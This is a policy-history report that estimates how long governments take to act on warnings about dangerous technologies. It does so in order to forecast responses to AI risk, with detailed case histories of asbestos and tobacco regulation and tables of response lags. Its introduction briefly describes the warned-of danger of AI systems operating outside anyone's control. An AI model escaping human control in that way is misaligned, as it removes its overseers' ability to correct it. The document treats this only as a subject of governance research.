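# How long institutions take to respond to warnings about AI risk, estimated from past hazards

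## What counts as a warning, a response and a lag

Governments have taken from a few years to a century to act on warnings about dangerous technologies. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring the people who breathed it. Britain banned the last permitted form of asbestos in 1999, a lag of 101 years. In 1973 biologists warned that recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, might produce dangerous microbes, and the United States issued rules for the research in 1976, a lag of three years. Scientists and company insiders are now warning about artificial intelligence, and it would be useful to know which of these responses, if either, the response to AI will resemble.

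The warnings about AI concern several dangers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes people using AI to attack computer networks or to help make biological and chemical weapons. It also describes loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Accidents are also a concern because AI agents act on their own, which leaves people less time to step in before a failure does harm. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December 2026 the leading models could often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Three years was a fast response for recombinant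 DNA, but AI is changing so quickly that a rule written for one kind of system may, three years later, first apply to a very different kind.

### Warnings and measures

For measuring lags, an early warning is the first public or official statement of a danger by a qualified person who gives evidence or a mechanism. A private company memo doesn't count, because no government could have acted on it, but a secret statement to a government does. The person must either point to harm that has already happened or explain how it would come about, which excludes a novelist who imagines a disaster. Deane's warning qualifies because inspecting factories was her job and she could cite a microscopic examination of the dust. Many of the gravest AI warnings rest on a mechanism, since the harm they describe has not happened.

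There are two kinds of response. The first measure is the first binding rule, or the first allocation of public money, aimed at the danger. A condition on a research grant counts as binding, since a researcher who breaks it can lose the money. The main measure is the rule or programme large enough to remove most of the danger. When a warning concerns something a government might want to develop before an enemy does, such as the atomic bomb, the main measure is the full-scale programme to develop it. The response lag is the number of years from the early warning to either measure, so anyone giving a figure for it has to say which measure they used.

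Speeches, summits and consultations do not count as responses, so the lag continues after them. Liu (2026) uses nearly the same definition in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article on AI-driven robots, where a response is substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory review, or delivers funded support. The definition here is a little stricter and excludes opening a review, because a review can run for years and lead to no action. Liu also points out that a government may respond promptly to the deployments it sees but not see most of them. Similarly, a first measure may arrive early but cover very little.

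### Three parts of the delay

A forty-year lag can have different causes. Officials may have disbelieved the warning, or they may have believed it and done nothing. Better evidence could help in the first case but not the second. We therefore divide the lag into three parts. The recognition lag runs from the warning until an official body acknowledges the danger. The decision lag runs from that acknowledgement to the adoption of a measure, and the implementation lag runs from adoption to the day the measure takes effect.

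Economists have long divided policy delays in this way. In *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman argued that governments should steady the economy through automatic rules rather than case-by-case decisions. To support this, he split the delay in such decisions into three parts: from the need for action to recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Textbooks now tend to use two terms. In *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, a chapter of his Macmillan macroeconomics textbook, Gregory Mankiw calls the time between a shock and the policy response the inside lag, and the time between the policy and its influence on the economy the outside lag. A central bank can change its policy in less than a day, but the economy takes about six months to react. Changes to American taxes have a longer inside lag because both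 houses of Congress and the president have to approve them.

Recognition and decision belong to the inside lag. Implementation mostly does too. Friedman counted the time a tax office needs to print forms and inform taxpayers as delay before the action, and safety laws can involve longer delays of the same kind. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but by Liu's account its obligations for one class of high-risk systems apply only from August 2028. The count excludes the outside lag, which runs from a working rule to a fall in harm. Some hazards have a long latency, the time between exposure and visible harm, so people keep falling ill for decades after a ban. That delay depends on biology, and no institution can shorten it after the ban.

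The lag for hazards starts at a different point from the lag in economics. Friedman measured from when the need for action arose, so the recognition lag could be negative if forecasters saw the need coming, though he thought their record too poor to rely on. For hazards, the lag starts at the warning, so no part of it can be negative, but the whole response may still come before any harm. People who warn about loss of control are asking for action before any harm, based on a forecast, and a sceptic can raise Friedman's objection about the forecasters' record.

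### How the choice of dates changes the answer

Take an invented case, a solvent that damages the liver.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | A company doctor notes liver damage among workers in a private memo |
| 1950 | A factory inspector describes twelve cases in a published report |
| 1958 | A hospital publishes a study comparing exposed and unexposed workers |
| 1964 | A health ministry committee accepts that the solvent causes the damage |
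| 1966 | Parliament requires warning labels |
| 1990 | Parliament bans the solvent |
| 1992 | The ban takes effect |

A defender of the government could measure the lag from the hospital study to the labels, arguing that twelve cases prove little, and get 8 years. With facts that are just as accurate, a critic could measure it from the memo to the date the ban took effect and get 46 years.

Under the definitions above, the early warning came in 1950. The first measure, the labels, followed after 16 years, and the main measure, the ban, after 40. The recognition lag was 14 years. The decision lag was 2 years for the labels and 26 for the ban, which took another 2 years to implement. This breakdown is much more informative than either of the partisan totals because it shows that most of the wait for labels came before officials accepted the evidence, while most of the wait for the ban came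 afterward.

Applying these definitions still takes judgement, such as deciding whether twelve cases amount to evidence, or whether labels were ever likely to remove most of the danger. But fixing the definitions before looking at the cases makes it harder to pick dates that suit a conclusion.

### The "Late lessons" histories

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency, is the best-known study that dates both warnings about hazards and the responses to them. The agency commissioned 14 case studies of hazards to workers, the public and the environment, including overfishing, radiation and mad cow disease. It asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning of harm appeared, and when and how regulators and others mainly acted or failed to act. It also asked what the costs of those actions and inactions were, who benefited from them,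 and what later decision-makers could learn.

The editors wanted to know whether governments could have acted earlier "without stifling innovation or compromising science", and they drew twelve lessons from the answers. The project was based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against serious or irreversible harm before they have strong proof of it. The editors also asked that the conclusions reflect what people knew at the time. This is sound advice but hard to follow, because anyone who searches an archive for the first warning already knows which danger turned out to be real.

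In the preface, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, the agency's director, suggested that a lack of political will had mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. In the terms used here, he blamed the decision lag more than the recognition lag. That is plausible, but the authors were not neutral judges of it, as the editors acknowledged. Joe Farman, who wrote the ozone chapter, had discovered the ozone hole. Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had run the first study to follow a group of exposed workers and had spent years in government trying to reduce their exposure. Such people know the documents better than anyone, but they are probably also inclined to date the first credible warning rather early.

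A further volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), gave its authors seven structuring questions and sent the chapters to outside reviewers. It added older hazards missing from the 2001 volume, such as lead in petrol and mercury, and newer technologies whose dangers were still in dispute, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. Every case in the 2001 volume was a false negative, the agency's term for a hazard that governments had treated as harmless until evidence of damage emerged. The editors had invited industry representatives to propose cases of the opposite kind but found none they considered suitable. The 2013 volume therefore opened with an analysis of false alarms, meaning warnings that led to regulation and later proved unfounded or much exaggerated, and concluded that they were rare.

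### From chemicals to AI

Writers on AI have since taken up the historical method, usually to learn what sort of rules work. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew on the early internet, consumer products and energy. They argued that evidence for policy should include historical experience and modelling as well as observed harms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses recombinant DNA as a precedent for continuing risky research under strict controls. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors, draws a different lesson, that self-policing by experts is never enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) systematically reviews the now-common comparisons with nuclear weapons. Counting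 the years between warning and response is a narrower exercise, and the essayist Gwern Branwen made some rough estimates of that kind in 2013.

This literature draws on an older idea, the pacing problem, which is the failure of law to keep up with technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) attributes it to the structure of legal institutions. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give some of the reasons: developers know more than regulators do, companies pay better and so attract the strongest people, and interest groups lobby to keep what benefits them. They add that AI could worsen the problem by speeding up science in general, giving governments more new technologies to deal with at once.

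*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed specialists in European AI policy in successive rounds. Most thought AI would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. One respondent objected that the lag of regulation behind innovation was "an old argument and not universally true", and the case of recombinant DNA supports that objection.

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who set it out in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

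If Collingridge was right, the shortest lag is not always the best one. A government that acts within a year of a warning may commit to the wrong rule. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the case of AI, since early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge's answer was to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions that people can later correct. The difference between a first measure and a main measure therefore matters, because a modest, reversible first measure may be worth adopting on evidence that would not justify a ban.

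### Rules for dating each case

The same rules apply to every historical case.

1. The clock starts in the year of the early warning. Where historians disagree about which statement came first, the earliest one that meets the definition counts.
2. Recognition comes in the year when a government body, or a committee that a government has set up, first acknowledges the danger in its own name.
3. A measure takes the date of its adoption: the year when a legislature passes a law, a ministry issues a rule, states agree on a treaty or a government commits the money. The implementation lag comes on top and stays separate. By this rule the British asbestos ban dates from 1999, when the regulations appeared, although the European Environment Agency puts the government's decision in 1998.
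4. Every lag belongs to a named country or treaty. The United States banned the hormone DES as a growth promoter for beef cattle in the 1970s and the European Union did so in 1987, so the same warning produced lags that differ by nearly ten years.
5. Lags are differences between calendar years, and any of them may be off by almost a year.
6. A disaster starts a separate clock. Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden event that puts a danger on the public agenda. In debates about AI people speak of a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger and might prompt action. The speed of the response to such an event says little about how long the earlier warnings waited.

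Some warnings have not yet led to a response. Statisticians call these cases censored. If a warning is thirty years old and no main measure exists, the lag is at least thirty years, but its full length is unknown. Leaving these cases out would make institutions look faster than they are.

The rules can make the seven cases comparable but not typical. Asbestos, tobacco, the ozone layer, climate change, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and the threat of quantum computers to encryption are all famous, and famous cases are a biased sample. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards whose effects were by then clear, which favours dangers that governments let run for a long time. A warning that officials heeded at once, with little effort, leaves no victims and attracts few historians. No one writes the history of a warning that officials ignored and that came to nothing, either.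 Some of the bias favours short lags, since recombinant DNA probably owes part of its fame to the speed of the response. A reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting estimate, should resemble the case being forecast. These seven cases show how short and how long a lag can be, but their average is not the lag of a typical warning.

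## Asbestos, from the 1898 warning to the bans

Asbestos is a mineral made of fine fibres that resist heat and flame. Mining of chrysotile, or white asbestos, began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. Lucy Deane gave her warning in 1898, while the industry was still young. David Gee and Morris Greenberg reconstructed what followed in Britain for the European Environment Agency. Gee had visited asbestos plants as a trade union's safety adviser, so he was not neutral, but readers can check most of the dates in published documents.

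### Britain's first rules

Deane listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that inspectors had watched that year because of their "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers". Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians. Nobody refuted or acted on these observations.

In 1899 Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry on industrial diseases in 1906, but added that he had heard factories were now taking considerable trouble to control the dust, so the disease was less likely. The committee left asbestos off its list of causes, and no one checked whether the other workers had died. Also in 1906,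 a French factory inspector reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work, but this report had little effect either.

After experiments on rats in 1911, Britain's Factory Department pressed manufacturers to install exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes. Its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Insurers may have moved first because they would have had to pay claims while waiting for proof.

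In 1924 the first inquest on an asbestos worker examined the death of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale. Her doctor said he saw ten to twelve such cases a year. A pathologist, W. Cooke, wrote up her case, and in 1927 doctors adopted the name asbestosis for the lung disease. More reports in 1928 led the government to order a survey by E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector. They examined 363 workers and published the results in 1930. About a quarter had asbestosis, including 66% of those with at least twenty years in the job and none of those with less than four. These figures were probably too low, since the survey left out people who had already quit due to illness.

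In 1931 the government issued the first regulations of their kind in the world, requiring dust control, medical checks and compensation. But they covered only parts of manufacturing and not the people who installed or repaired asbestos products, who often breathed more dust. Inspectors brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

### Cancer and the European bans

Doctors in several countries reported lung cancer in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and Germany began compensating victims in 1943. In 1953 the asbestos company Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study deaths among its workers at Rochdale. Among those with twenty or more years of exposure, he found ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the findings, but he published them in 1955. The British government took another thirty years to compensate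 workers for lung cancer from asbestos, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

Cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, suggested that asbestos endangered many more people than previously thought. In 1960 the pathologist J. C. Wagner and his colleagues described 47 cases from South Africa's asbestos mining areas. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some while playing on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, reported that 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years of exposure had asbestosis, and that the group's lung cancer rate was seven times normal. By then most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

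Britain still took 35 years to ban asbestos. New regulations in 1969 limited factory dust but did not account for cancer, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later estimated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at the permitted dust level. In 1979 a government committee recommended banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn. The government acted on the committee's advice after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma after working in an asbestos factory for a few months. Britain's full ban followed in 1999. The European Union adopted a ban that year and gave member states until 2005 to apply it.

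### Why proof took so long

Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes asbestos, and mesothelioma after about 40. Doll's 1955 study therefore measured the effects of dust from the 1930s or earlier. A manufacturer could reply, often correctly, that the factories were cleaner now. Nobody could show that the new conditions were dangerous until another twenty years had passed, and by then the factories were cleaner again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Murray's reassurance in 1906 was an early example. In 1964, researchers who had followed Doll's workers suggested that the danger to life in the regulated parts of the factory might be gone, although many workers there had not had time to develop cancer.

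Deaths from asbestos were also hard to count. Deane had written in 1898 that only comparative statistics of deaths or health would be convincing, and that inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to collect them. Visitors to a factory met the workers who were well enough to be there. When Turner Brothers' doctor went to the Canadian mines in 1952, he was reassured by the active men over seventy still employed. Selikoff had to use trade union records because a company refused him access to its own. In London, Molly Newhouse used hospital records going back to 1917 to trace 76 people with mesothelioma. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of one factory. Better records would have shortened the delay, even though the time between exposure and disease was fixed.

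Asbestos companies had strong reasons not to investigate the harm their products caused. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease. Some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead of asbestos since the 1940s, but asbestos cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes. An industry representative called Selikoff a "disturbing sore thumb". According to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*, industry groups were still trying to discredit him in the 1990s and 2000s, a strategy similar to the tobacco industry's.

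### The American ban and the burden of proof

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, set its first asbestos limit in 1971 and later tightened it sixtyfold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on a ban in 1979, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and in 1989 it prohibited almost all asbestos products in stages running to 1996. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. The ban survived only for new uses and for products that had already left the market.

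The law allowed EPA to act against an "unreasonable risk", but only with the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. Judge Jerry Smith wrote in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) that before banning a product, EPA had to consider milder options, such as warning labels or limits on use, beginning with the mildest. It had to work out the costs and benefits of each and show that none would reduce the risk enough. EPA had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation. It had also declined to assess the dangers of substitutes, despite credible evidence that asbestos-free replacement brakes might cause more road deaths. EPA had the burden of proof, so any gap in its analysis counted in favour of continued sale.

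EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. The cost per life was much higher for some products. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million. But EPA had counted only the lives saved by 2000, a period of thirteen years. Asbestos cancers take decades to appear, so the same latency that had delayed the evidence of harm also made the benefits of a ban look small. EPA left the later lives as "unquantified benefits", and the judges refused to let these outweigh the costs. Smith pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation ended.

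Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023) uses EPA's archives to dispute the conclusion of many environmentalists and officials that the law's cost test had made a ban impossible. She argues that EPA could have justified the ban on cost grounds with the information it had. She blames the failure on a long fight with the White House budget office over which agency should deal with asbestos, and on EPA's refusal to put full numbers on the benefits. The court's opinion partly supports her. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths, and Smith wrote that the judges would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the manufacturers had disputed only EPA's figures. But the court's main objection was that EPA had not compared a total ban with milder rules, and better figures for the ban alone would not have fixed that. The ban was difficult to defend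 under the legal test, and EPA also prepared its case badly.

EPA never reissued the rule. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA not to consider cost when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. EPA finished a new risk evaluation in 2020 and, in March 2024, banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported.

That ban is still in force, though EPA came close to reopening it. In June 2025 EPA asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the lawsuits against the ban while it reconsidered the rule, which would take about 30 months, as Chemical Processing reported in *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*. EPA dropped the plan in July and defended the ban in court in June 2026, according to Gelman (2026) in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*. The chemical companies' associations thought the ban too strict, while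 a union and several health groups thought it too weak. On November 19, 2026, Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), writing for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had shown standing, the concrete injury a party needs to sue.

The judges did not rule on whether EPA had justified the ban, so the decision does little to protect other rules. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, as Bergeson reported in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (2026).

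### The lags

All the response lags start with Deane's warning.

| Measure | Response lag | Recognition | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British dust rules, 1931 | 33 years | 32 years | 1 year | About a year or less |
| British ban, 1999 | 101 years | 32 years | 69 years | Less than a year |
| American chrysotile ban, 2024 | 126 years | At most 73 years | At least 53 years | Up to 13 years |

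British recognition dates from Merewether and Price's survey in 1930. An earlier possible date is 1911, when the Factory Department began to press for ventilation, but its later inquiries found no case for further action. American recognition came no later than 1971, when a regulator acknowledged the danger by setting a limit. The American implementation lag is long because of the phase-out. EPA's *Risk Management for Asbestos, Part 1* gives some chlorine plants up to twelve years to convert and lets one government nuclear site use asbestos gaskets through 2037.

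Britain's 69-year decision lag, from 1930 to the 1999 ban, overstates how long the government waited once the evidence for a ban was strong. In 1930, officials knew about asbestosis, which dust control could plausibly have prevented. The case for a total ban rested largely on cancer, and especially on the lack of any known safe exposure. The 39 years from Wagner's 1960 paper to the ban is a fairer measure, though that is still very slow.

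The bans also came after most asbestos use had ended. The European Union imported more than 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 but only 100,000 in 1993. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) puts American consumption of raw asbestos at less than 0.1% of its peak in the early 1970s. EPA could value the cancers that the new ban would prevent at only about $6,000 a year. Workplace limits, lawsuits and substitutes had probably already caused most of this decline. The 101 and 126 years between the warning and the legal bans therefore overstate how long exposure stayed near its peak.

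Rothschild cites a low estimate of 300,000 American deaths from asbestos over the twentieth century, and a more recent one of over 40,000 a year. The yearly figure depends on modelling, because doctors often cannot tell whether asbestos or smoking caused a particular lung cancer. For the European Union, Gee and Greenberg gave a figure of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over the 35 years from about 2000. They also cite a Dutch estimate of 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, given that the Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, soon after experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of them.

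## Tobacco, from the 1950 cancer studies to regulation

In 1950, five years before he published his cancer figures for the Rochdale asbestos factory, Richard Doll helped to identify smoking as a much more common cause of lung cancer. Recorded deaths from the disease in England and Wales had risen from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and better diagnosis could explain only part of the increase. Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill were both smokers, and at first they suspected car exhaust and tarred roads, according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*.

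### The 1950 studies

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) used a case-control design, which compares the past habits of people who already have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Four interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and similar age, usually in the same hospital. Nearly all the men smoked, so the comparison depended on the few who did not.

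| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| With other diseases | 622 | 27 |

The odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2 among the cancer patients and 622 to 27 in the comparison group, an odds ratio of 14. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so the men who smoked were roughly 14 times as likely to get lung cancer as those who didn't. Because only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, the true ratio could be much lower or higher, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The risk also rose with the amount smoked. Taking the risk for non-smokers as 1, Doll and Hill tentatively put it at 19 for people who smoked about ten cigarettes a day and 49 for those who smoked about 35.

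Ernest Wynder, an American medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon and heavy smoker, had published similar results a few months earlier. Of the 605 men with lung cancer in their study, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other hospital patients of the same ages.

A case-control study is quick because nobody has to wait for healthy people to fall ill. But it can't by itself give a smoker's chance of getting cancer, since the researchers choose how many people without the disease to include. It also depends on patients' memories and on unbiased interviewers, and Doll and Hill's interviewers nearly always knew who had which cancer. However, they had questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These people reported smoking about as much as the other patients without the disease, so the interviewers had probably not exaggerated how much the lung cancer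 patients smoked.

Even a real association might not be causal. Doll and Hill ruled out the idea that cancer made people smoke, because the smoking came first, and they could not think of anything likely to cause both. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised the tobacco industry, later suggested that genes might cause both. Inhaling also seemed to make no difference to the risk, which was awkward for the causal explanation.

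Cohort studies, which follow people forward in time, soon removed most of the doubt. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed older American men for 44 months and found a yearly death rate from lung cancer of 12.8 per 100,000 among those who had never smoked and 127.2 among those who smoked only cigarettes. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates scientific acceptance of the link to 1954.

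### From acceptance to the first rules

In February 1954 Iain Macleod, the British health minister, told Parliament that smoking and lung cancer were connected, though not in a simple way. The Ministry of Health fully accepted Doll and Hill's conclusion in June 1957, but did little except encourage local authorities to educate the public.

Out of frustration, George Godber, the ministry's deputy chief medical officer, looked for help outside the government (Berridge, 2007, *Medicine and the Public*). The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, had refused in 1956 to advise the public about smoking. Godber and Charles Fletcher, a chest physician, persuaded its new president, Robert Platt, to take up the subject. The College published a report in March 1962, hired a publicity consultant and held its first press conference. When a reporter said that a heavy smoker of 55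 had only a one in 23 chance of lung cancer each year, Platt asked if he would fly with an airline that crashed one in 23 of its planes. The report called for limits on advertising, higher taxes, public education and restrictions on smoking in public places.

The British government accepted the science, but Lord Hailsham, who led the cabinet committee on smoking, told manufacturers that ministers did not want "any catastrophic change in smoking habits". He preferred health education and voluntary limits on advertising. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965.

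In the United States, Surgeon General Leroy Burney, the government's chief public health officer, called excessive smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957, according to *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*. His successor, Luther Terry, appointed a committee to review the evidence and let the tobacco companies object to candidates, which made it hard for them to call the panel biased. In January 1964 the committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. It had reviewed 25 case-control studies and seven cohort studies, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. In the cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at about 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among the company's workers, because they compared the workers with the general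 population, which includes people too ill to work.

Congress passed a labelling law in 1965, and from 1966 every cigarette pack carried a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues, who use the tobacco case to argue for transparency in AI, report that tobacco companies had lobbied for this single line instead of a stronger warning. The companies had also opposed a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on the pack. The federal law barred states from requiring their own pack warnings, including stronger ones. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, starting in January 1971.

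The scientific case had changed little between 1957 and these reviews. The reviews gave it authority and publicity, and politicians could no longer treat it as the opinion of a few statisticians. Britain adopted its first measure three years after the College's report, and the United States did so one year after Terry's committee reported.

### The industry's campaign

The British Medical Journal editorial *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950) noted a shortage of convincing experimental evidence. Wynder and Graham supplied some in 1953, when they painted cigarette tar on mice and about half developed tumours. The heads of the American tobacco companies met that December to plan a response. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, called the mouse experiments inconclusive,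 and promised to pay for independent research.

John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced the tobacco companies that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies and Hill set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which gave grants to university scientists and publicised sceptics. Much of the research concerned cancer in general and could not show whether cigarettes were safe. The companies kept asking for more proof, and they could do so indefinitely because the most direct proof, an experiment that assigned people to smoke for decades, would have been unethical.

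Documents that employees leaked or courts made public show that some people in the companies privately accepted evidence that the companies disputed in public. In February 1953, eleven months before the Frank Statement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A 1969 memo from the same company contained the words "Doubt is our product." In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

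The companies also used voluntary agreements to avoid binding rules. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the industry knew such agreements were ineffective. The agreements also helped the companies gain access to ministers. Hailsham had negotiated such an agreement in 1962 and thought the informal approach would suit other issues too.

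### Lawsuits and disclosure

American smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, but for about forty years the companies paid them almost nothing, partly because jurors blamed smokers for choosing to smoke. From 1994, states sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies found it harder to use the smoker's choice as a defence in these cases, because the plaintiff was no longer the smoker. In November 1998 they settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on their marketing.

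That agreement and a separate settlement with Minnesota forced the companies to release millions of pages of documents. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* notes that the companies still withhold some important documents by claiming legal privilege. In 1999 the Justice Department sued the industry under a law against organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish corrections. After appeals, the first corrections appeared on television and in major newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

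The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew on company documents about nicotine when it claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that authority. In 2003, member states of the World Health Organization adopted a tobacco convention that commits its parties to measures such as large warnings and advertising bans. The United States never ratified it. Disclosure of the company documents probably helped bring about regulation, but Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009, more than a decade after the documents became public.

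### How much of the delay came from doubt?

Resistance to the cancer findings began before the industry's campaign. In the early 1950s, Doll was surprised by the "great reluctance" of doctors and scientists to accept his conclusions. Thun attributes this reluctance mainly to most of them being smokers. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80% of British men smoked in 1950. *Preventing Tobacco Related Cancers* (1997) puts the share of American physicians who smoked at more than two thirds. The journal of the American Medical Association printed cigarette advertisements until 1954. Doctors' own smoking mattered less later. When the Royal College's committee added a smoker, all its other members were already non-smokers.

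Doubt about the science can't fully explain Britain's delay, because ministers did little even after they accepted the evidence. Just before the College's report came out in 1962, three ministers described lung cancer as largely preventable and asked whether preventing it was the government's job. Berridge attributes their caution to tobacco's value to the Treasury, the fear of losing votes and the place of smoking in ordinary life. Officials also argued that higher taxes would hurt the poor and tobacco growers in Rhodesia. Ministers met the manufacturers only after making the main decisions, yet Britain took until 1965 to adopt its first measure, as long as the United States did. Doubt may have contributed to the delay, since British manufacturers also defended cigarettes in public and the evidence was still contested in the 1950s.

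Addiction also slowed the response, because many smokers found it hard to act on a warning and politicians did not want to punish them for it. Aubrey Lewis, a psychiatrist on the Royal College's committee, found no good evidence that health education could make committed smokers quit. Addiction and the industry's campaign reinforced each other, because executives who denied that nicotine was addictive could present smoking as a free choice.

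Lisa Bero wrote in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume that from the 1970s the industry reused its 1950s methods to dispute the risks of second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) give a precise figure for one delay, reporting that Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy held up an American government assessment of those risks for two and a half years, until December 1992. The strategy relied on political and administrative tactics, so even here doubt was only part of the cause.

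The campaign probably explains little of the delay before 1954 and more of the delay after 1965, when it helped companies defeat lawsuits and defend weak laws. Nobody has shown that governments would have regulated cigarettes promptly without it, and the British case suggests they would not have.

### The lags

| Measure | Response lag | Recognition | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
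| British ban on television advertising, 1965 | 15 years | 4 years | 11 years | Less than a year |
| American warning labels, 1965 | 15 years | 7 years | 8 years | About a year or less |
| American FDA authority, 2009 | 59 years | 7 years | 52 years | Less than a year for the basic authority |

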